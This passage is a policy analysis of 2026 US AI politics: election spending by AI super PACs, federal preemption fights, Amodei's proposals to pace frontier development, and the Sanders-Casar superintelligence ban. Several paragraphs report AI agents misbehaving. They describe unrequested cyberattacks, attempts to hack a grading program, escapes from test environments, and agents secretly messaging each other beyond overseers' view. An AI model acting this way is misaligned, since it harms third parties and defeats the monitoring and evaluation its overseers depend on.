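The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than 40 percent of it on the race for the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. When Leading the Future announced its campaign against him, its leaders said that laws like his "threaten American competitiveness, limit economic growth" and weaken national security. Its ads instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software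 to immigration authorities. The group's leaders evidently did not expect the combined economic and security argument to persuade Manhattan Democrats. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

| Race | AI money | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost | Stan |
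| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost | Stan |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost | White |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost | White |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election | White |
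| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won | White |

Four of these results come from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), which gives a lower figure for the South Carolina spending, nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, Graham's opponent there, called Graham "Data Center Darline." The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported a losing Republican in Kansas with an ad that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit."

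These results are weak evidence of whether voters accept the China argument. Republicans backed by both networks lost in a year when Republicans were losing nearly everywhere. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the candidates they backed in safe seats would have won anyway. Leading the Future's caution is better evidence. It finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

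### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3, 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to Associated Press figures quoted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided few people's votes outside some local contests. These accounts are compatible, since an issue can help candidates in a few places without explaining a national landslide.

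The result weakened the case for preemption almost immediately. On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act in which federal rules would set a minimum, so companies would also have to follow any stricter state laws. That is close to the patchwork that the industry had set out to remove. CCIA had not been among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill.

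The FRONTIER Act will expire when the old Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger version early in 2027, perhaps one that requires government approval of the most powerful models. On election night, Democrats looked set for as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives, so they would need only a few Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any federal AI law. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

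Until Congress acts, companies will keep facing different rules in different states. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect this patchwork to outlast the election, though they think a federal standard is now possible.

### Why the votes were missing

The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports a single national rule, whether strict or lenient. While Congress was considering a moratorium with no federal rules, companies that wanted a single standard and companies that wanted no standard could support the same text. The June 2026 draft divided them. NetChoice had good reason to welcome a single rulebook, but it objected to the draft's contents.

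Republicans could also vote against preemption without denying that the country was in a race with China. Blackburn and DeSantis did not need Dorsey's argument that regulation would help America win, because they could argue that children and local power supplies mattered too. It was easy to name people who stood to lose from preemption, such as Tennessee musicians and parents worried about chatbots, but nobody could measure the promised gain of a slightly better chance of staying ahead of China.

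Chip makers had succeeded by attaching provisions to must-pass bills, but those provisions sent money to the states. Preemption took power away from states, and governors and attorneys general of both parties complained to their own members of Congress. Cruz's version also threatened to withhold federal money. Supporters might have done better by offering states something in return, such as the strong federal child-safety law that Blackburn had said she wanted before Congress blocked the states from acting.

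The argument was more successful at delaying regulation than at winning votes. It helped OpenAI and its allies defeat SB 1047, and Trump could use it to justify an executive order without asking Congress. Congress passed no safety rules for frontier AI in 2025 or 2026, though divisions among supporters of regulation also contributed.

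## Proposals from AI companies to slow development, 2026

While Congress debated who should regulate AI companies, the heads of several of them said they wanted to slow development. In 2023, critics of a proposed pause had warned that China would keep going. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that warning in September 2026 and proposed a slowdown designed to take it into account.

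### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, and Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the early signers. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors," and wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter listed dangers such as propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control, but did not mention China or American security.

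Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission on AI, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed the letter's proposed six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China." The investor Bill Ackman compared a pause to delaying the Manhattan Project and letting the Nazis catch up. No leading lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

Chinese companies took about a year or longer to match GPT-4, so the United States would probably have kept its lead through a six-month halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) objects to the halt on different grounds. He writes that it "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so in his view studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human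 psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The signers did have a plan for the time, which was for the labs to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. Amodei's first step in 2026 was also to bring in outside experts.

### A petition from inside the labs

In the summer of 2026, the federal government briefly limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said the purpose was to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, writes that the restriction began in June and lasted twenty days. It limited who could use finished models but did not stop Anthropic from building better ones.

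On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not call for an immediate slowdown, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case one becomes necessary.

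Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the signers as writing that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do the work of designing better AI systems, each generation can speed up the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Whether to curb this process was the biggest question in the debate about pacing, according to the blog Noahpinion. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it.

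OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. They wanted the government involved because neither company could safely slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two companies might both prefer a slower race, but each gains by speeding up, either to take the lead if its rival slows or to avoid falling behind if its rival speeds up. Both therefore speed up unless someone can enforce an agreement between them.

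That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. This became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts many of the world's downloadable AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Incidents involving AI models gave supporters of pacing a security argument that did not depend on China. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey Democrat, cited models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their test environments and hacked real organizations. He wanted mandatory rules, especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

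### Amodei's three steps

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His post had 172 million views about a week later, when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. On September 12, Amodei published his essay.

He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a badly behaved swarm could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable one could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a fear, not as the result of a calculation. His plan had three steps:

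1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in their way.
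3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Under this plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making each one safe. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." He opened with the diseases AI might cure and the growth it might bring.

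A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Amodei agreed that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He argued that Chinese projects would take the risks American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thought American companies could slow down only by the amount of their lead. To protect that lead, he wanted Washington to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using data centers abroad.

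Amodei's combined argument for restraint accepts most of the China argument against it. In the notation used earlier, he agrees with Cruz that *L*, the loss from a Chinese lead, is enormous. He tries to keep *p*, the added probability of such a lead, close to zero by never slowing development for longer than the US head start.

### How much time a lead can buy

The size of the lead limits how much time such a slowdown can gain. Suppose American companies are *G* months ahead, and both countries would normally advance at the same speed. If American companies slow to a fraction *s* of that speed, then:

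time until China draws level = *G* ÷ (1 − *s*)

delay gained by then = (1 − *s*) × *G* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *G*

If American companies have a six-month lead and slow to half speed, China catches up after twelve months. By then, the American companies are six months behind where they would have been. A milder slowdown can last longer before China catches up, but it gains the same six months in total.

Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The measured American lead of three to seven months is probably too short to allow that much delay, even if unreleased models make the real lead somewhat longer. He therefore also needs China to slow down, either because it lacks chips or because it agrees to. This calculation may be too pessimistic, however, because Chinese companies learn from American models and imitate them, so they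 might slow somewhat when the Americans did.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that "lead" is too vague a term to rely on so heavily. One country can have the better model while the other has more robots, factories or trained engineers, and drones need minerals and supply chains as well as software. He also finds it contradictory to fear that AI will escape human control in America but assume that it will obey the Chinese government. That charge is partly unfair, since Amodei mentioned the risk of Chinese developers losing control before he discussed drones. The vagueness is a problem for the plan, however, because companies cannot slow down by exactly the amount of their lead unless they agree on how to measure it.

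### How industry, Washington and Beijing answered

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Elon Musk also agreed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Parekh. Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed slowing down. Developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they trained less.

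On September 13, reporters asked President Trump in Ireland about the proposed slowdown. He said that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins." The companies whose leaders had called for the slowdown build most of the models that are meant to keep the United States ahead. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we can put guardrails" but complaining of "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen." PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) also reported that he had rejected calls for greater oversight.

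China's commerce ministry also criticized Amodei's essay, saying it showed that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state newspaper Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers, who said Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to hold China back. Another, Liu Shaoshan, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, which is close to what securitization theorists would predict.

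Some Americans made the same criticism. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) wrote that Amodei was agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and noted that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China."

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics also suspected that the leading companies wanted protection from their rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thought regulation should come from outside the industry, whether or not Amodei's concern was sincere.

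Anthropic's views on chips had drawn suspicion earlier. Amodei had compared chip sales to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." In February, RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) responded that the sales were bad for Anthropic, not for the United States. Xiao Qian, one of the Chinese researchers, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models that anyone can download.

Anthropic's critics have tied its warnings about China to a wish to restrict downloadable models generally, which would hurt American startups too. The company replied in July, in a statement Willison quoted, that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." In the same document, it asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Anthropic would benefit from such a crackdown, but it is much narrower than a ban.

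The endorsements from Altman and Musk also count against the suspicion, since they run companies that Anthropic was beating. However, companies that are behind may have their own reasons for wanting the leader to slow down. Who benefits would depend on the rule. Requiring every company to advance at the same reduced speed would freeze the current ranking and benefit Anthropic, while limiting only models above some level of capability would restrain the leader first and let others catch up.

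Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, said in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that as of September, companies still had to decide whether "paced" development referred to what models could do, how much computing power went into them, or how a company divided its resources between running current models and building new ones. Amodei had set out ideas, but Leicht had seen little substantive response from the rest of the industry.

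### Why competitors may need permission to slow down

AI companies that agree with each other to slow development may be breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and competitors that jointly hold back a product can face criminal charges or have to pay customers three times their losses. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to slow the development of pollution-control equipment, and they settled the same year. Companies may not be able to defend such an agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who argued that their profession's ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

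Competitors can usually cooperate on safety tests and technical standards, because these do not limit how much anyone produces. An agreement to slow development is legally much riskier. Congress has protected cooperation between competitors before, including in a 1984 law that reduced the legal risks of joint research and helped consortia like SEMATECH. But that law encouraged joint research, while Amodei wanted companies to agree to slow some of their research.

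He therefore asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

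On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Their case is difficult because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a complaint must include facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. Executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to anything. But Altman's promise to match Anthropic gives the subscribers a fact they can cite, and the suit could make company lawyers cautious even if it fails.

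The government could remove the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. But Leicht noted that some people thought Trump could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

### The Xi visit and the White House Accord

On September 20, four days before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese officials in New York. The US side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent said more openness between the world's top two AI powers was very important, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He described the arrangement as a channel for communication, not a treaty. Greer said controls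 on AI chips and chip-making equipment were not up for discussion.

Beijing did not immediately accept, but the White House announced steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China in its fact sheet on the state visit. Amodei later applauded the White House for these steps. A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

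On September 29 Trump gathered technology leaders in Washington and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI companies. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* identifies four layers of oversight, with internal and outside audits, and reports that the White House was considering making them binding.

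Sixteen days after dismissing the calls for a slowdown, Trump had thus accepted some of the measures proposed alongside them. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits and board oversight check how carefully a company works but do not limit how fast its models improve.

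### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law built on five principles:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must test the models and submit to audits.
- They must admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

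The first three would make companies show what they are doing, and the last two would limit what they can do. A speed limit set by law would also avoid the antitrust problem in his September plan.

Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology would bring great benefits, and that companies could build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing it could be built safely, he wrote, the company would stop. His opposition to a pause put him at odds with Bernie Sanders, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause only if it was a verifiable worldwide freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is unlikely. His condition resembles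 that of the 2023 signers, who asked for a verifiable pause that included all key actors.

Amodei opposed using a federal bill to override stronger state rules, writing that it should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling." He also wrote that companies that complied with the bill should still be liable for harm caused by their negligence. This is further evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants protection, because companies seeking protection usually ask for preemption of state rules and a shield from lawsuits.

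In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with both positions but doubted the strategy behind them. Amodei said Anthropic competes at the frontier to lead a "race to the top," in which other companies copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replied that this also pushes them to build superintelligence faster, and that the trade-off is a bad one if even Anthropic's practices are inadequate. Amodei acknowledged that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thought Anthropic's record justified the approach.

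The essay also repeated his support for chip controls. According to Mowshowitz, he backed the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, the three measures the House later included in its final defense bill.

### Do chip controls help or hinder a slowdown?

Chip controls are supposed to make a slowdown acceptable to Americans who fear China, because they protect the US lead that a slowdown would use up. But a global slowdown also needs China's agreement, and Beijing objects to the controls. The controls may therefore make the second of Amodei's steps easier and the third harder.

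In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed," and that he was particularly worried about a race between equally matched countries. A comfortable lead gives a country time to be careful that it would not have if it were level with its rival. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a government with such a lead would choose to use it to improve safety.

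So far there is little evidence that chip controls win hawks over to a slowdown. The controls are popular, and by December the three bills were close to passing, but pacing had made no comparable progress in Congress. A writer in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, accepted Anthropic's requests to stop smuggling, close loopholes and protect American models from imitation, but accused the company of using export controls as "a rhetorical cudgel" to win regulations that would entrench its position. That article appeared before the September essay, but it shows how easily a hawk can accept the chip controls and reject everything else. Trump also treated the American lead as something to extend rather than as time to work on safety.

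Amodei has little power to change this. He wants the controls whether or not anyone slows down, so he cannot offer to support them in exchange for limits on the pace of development. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already asking for tighter controls in July, two months before Amodei proposed pacing, because Chinese companies were closing the gap. Gottheimer backed the employees' statement because of what escaped AI systems might do, and did not need assurance that America would stay ahead. A few cases cannot show what would have happened without the controls, which may have kept some hawks from attacking a slowdown.

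The claim that chip controls make Chinese agreement less likely has better support. Xiang cited the restrictions on chips, computing power and models in explaining why he thought the proposal was hostile. Stanciuc describes the controls as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen, and the American side refused to discuss them. Bauschard points to a more dangerous possibility, citing a 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics. The report warned that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

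But China might reject a slowdown even without the export controls it objects to. The Trump administration began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, and eight months later Beijing still dismissed the call for a slowdown as "fearmongering." A freeze would also leave China in second place, which gave it another reason to refuse. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, thinks China's answer probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position, and that it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

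The hotline also suggests that some cooperation can survive the chip controls, though a hotline requires far less cooperation than a slowdown would. In a stronger example from the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, while Western countries were still denying the Soviets advanced computers. But the Soviets had roughly as many missiles as the Americans by then, so the agreement did not keep them behind. The export controls also did not cover the missiles that the agreement limited, whereas the current controls cover chips, which a slowdown would have to count and limit.

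Chip controls could still help bring about an agreement if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange. A government that expects to fall further behind has more reason to accept a joint limit, especially if it gets chips in return. But Beijing would have to believe that the controls were effective and that the United States would relax them. It is uncertain whether Beijing would believe they were effective while smuggling continues, and Greer ruled out relaxing them. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president will find it harder to offer to relax them.

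An agreement would also require each country to check what the other was doing. Singer called the science of verification "nascent" and said it was not yet clear what was technically possible. The July signers had asked for work on this problem. Verification tools would be useful whichever side is right about chips, because American companies also need them in order to trust one another.

The companies have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic sold about $81 billion worth of shares on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of trading, according to the Associated Press. Its chief executive had called for a slowdown less than ten weeks earlier. Investors may have believed that a slowdown would limit new models without hurting sales of existing ones, or they may not have expected one to happen. Anthropic is a public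 benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest against profit. But they now also answer to shareholders who paid for rapid growth and might not accept a slowdown long enough to matter.

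## Bills to pause or ban advanced AI, and local votes against data centers

Some members of Congress did not want companies that answer to shareholders to set the speed of AI development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models. They argued mainly that AI could cause a catastrophe and that a few billionaires should not decide everyone's future. In December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also called for a pause, but for national-security reasons. Between the two announcements, voters in dozens of towns chose to restrict the data centers that AI companies depend on.

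### A 30-word statement and its signers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. A preamble lists economic and security dangers together, from people becoming economically obsolete to threats to national security and human extinction, without mentioning China.

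More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Other signers included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

These people could agree because the sentence leaves so much open. It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how anyone would recognize superintelligence, what would happen to a company that built it, or, most importantly, whether the United States should stop before China does. People who wanted a worldwide treaty and people who wanted Congress to act the next day could both sign it.

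Politicians soon used the statement to support more specific measures. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed halting data center construction. The summary of their bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the statement and names Hinton and Bengio. But the statement does not mention data centers, and signing it did not commit anyone to opposing them.

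### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act addresses questions that the statement left open, including what counts as superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system qualifies if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power. The sponsors had narrowed the first definition since they announced the bill on September 3. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, had included systems that matched human performance "across a broad range" of tasks.

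The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. That is low enough to include GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate and came out in 2023. But it would miss some strong models. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's active parameters (the numbers it uses at each step) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For the DeepSeek model underlying R1, that gives:

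6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is only a third of the threshold. As training methods improve, more capable models will fit under it.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The Senate might therefore extend the pause for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. Afterward, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

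The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," traits that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify the system's own functions. This ban applies regardless of how much computing a system took to train, so it could cover the models that the threshold misses, and a great deal else. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the traits. The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can already automate research.

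Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes most regulation, but this objection is strong. A company could not tell from the bill's text which of its current products were legal, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The pause might not apply to all systems, but the list of traits covers much more than he suggested.

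### Catastrophe, jobs and billionaires

Sanders's security argument is about the technology itself. His office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. It also quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if they could not make it safe. These promises help Sanders because they make it harder for the companies to call a halt absurd.

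His economic argument is about who gets the money from AI and who loses work. In October 2025 his Senate staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got this figure by asking ChatGPT how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, which is an unreliable basis for a forecast. In June 2026 he proposed a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund conflicts somewhat with the ban, because banning the most capable systems would probably make that stock worth less.

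Opponents answered the economic argument. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* credits private investment, from railroads to computers, with making the United States the wealthiest and most powerful country on Earth. Christian Britschgi, quoted by Reason (2026), noted that Sanders tacitly accepts that data centers will be hugely profitable. Reason added that companies earn those profits by selling people things they value more than the price. That fairly describes customers who subscribe to a chatbot, but it leaves out translators whose clients no longer need them.

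### Who joined the bill and who held back

Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

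Some who shared the sponsors' worries did not go as far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary." He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna of California, the top Democrat on the House's China committee, responded on the day of the bill's release by asking for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards," which would bind both countries but be much less restrictive than a ban.

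The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, thinks a temporary pause might be justified but opposed the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind." He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, that would let companies build more powerful general systems once they had demonstrated to a capable independent authority that they could control those systems. Marcus was responding to the bill's September 3 summary, but the later text kept the permanent ban.

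As his objection shows, the sponsors lost part of the 2025 statement when they turned it into a bill. The statement asks for a prohibition that scientists and the public could eventually lift, but under the bill only another act of Congress could lift the ban. Someone who signed the statement could therefore consistently oppose the bill.

Republican critics of AI companies also had reasons not to back the bill from Sanders and Casar, which would create a new cabinet department. Bannon attended the same September conference on AI as Sanders, but that did not mean he would support the bill. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee and a prominent critic of data centers, wanted rules to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race." In the Senate, Josh Hawley had already introduced a different kind of bill in 2025. It would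 have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangerous behavior and fine companies at least $1 million a day if they refused, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. House members had a milder option in the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Common Dreams reported that the act's guidelines for deploying AI agents would be voluntary.

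### China and the order of events

Ten days before the bill appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium because "China will overlap us." He proposed that company leaders meet with Congress to find the right balance (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026)). That same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

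Vice President JD Vance has made a more worrying version of the argument, warning that the United States might be unable to pause alone even if powerful AI became destabilizing, because China could leap ahead. The House Select Committee on China cited his warning in a letter on AI policy. By this reasoning, Vance could accept nearly everything Sanders says about the danger and still oppose a pause.

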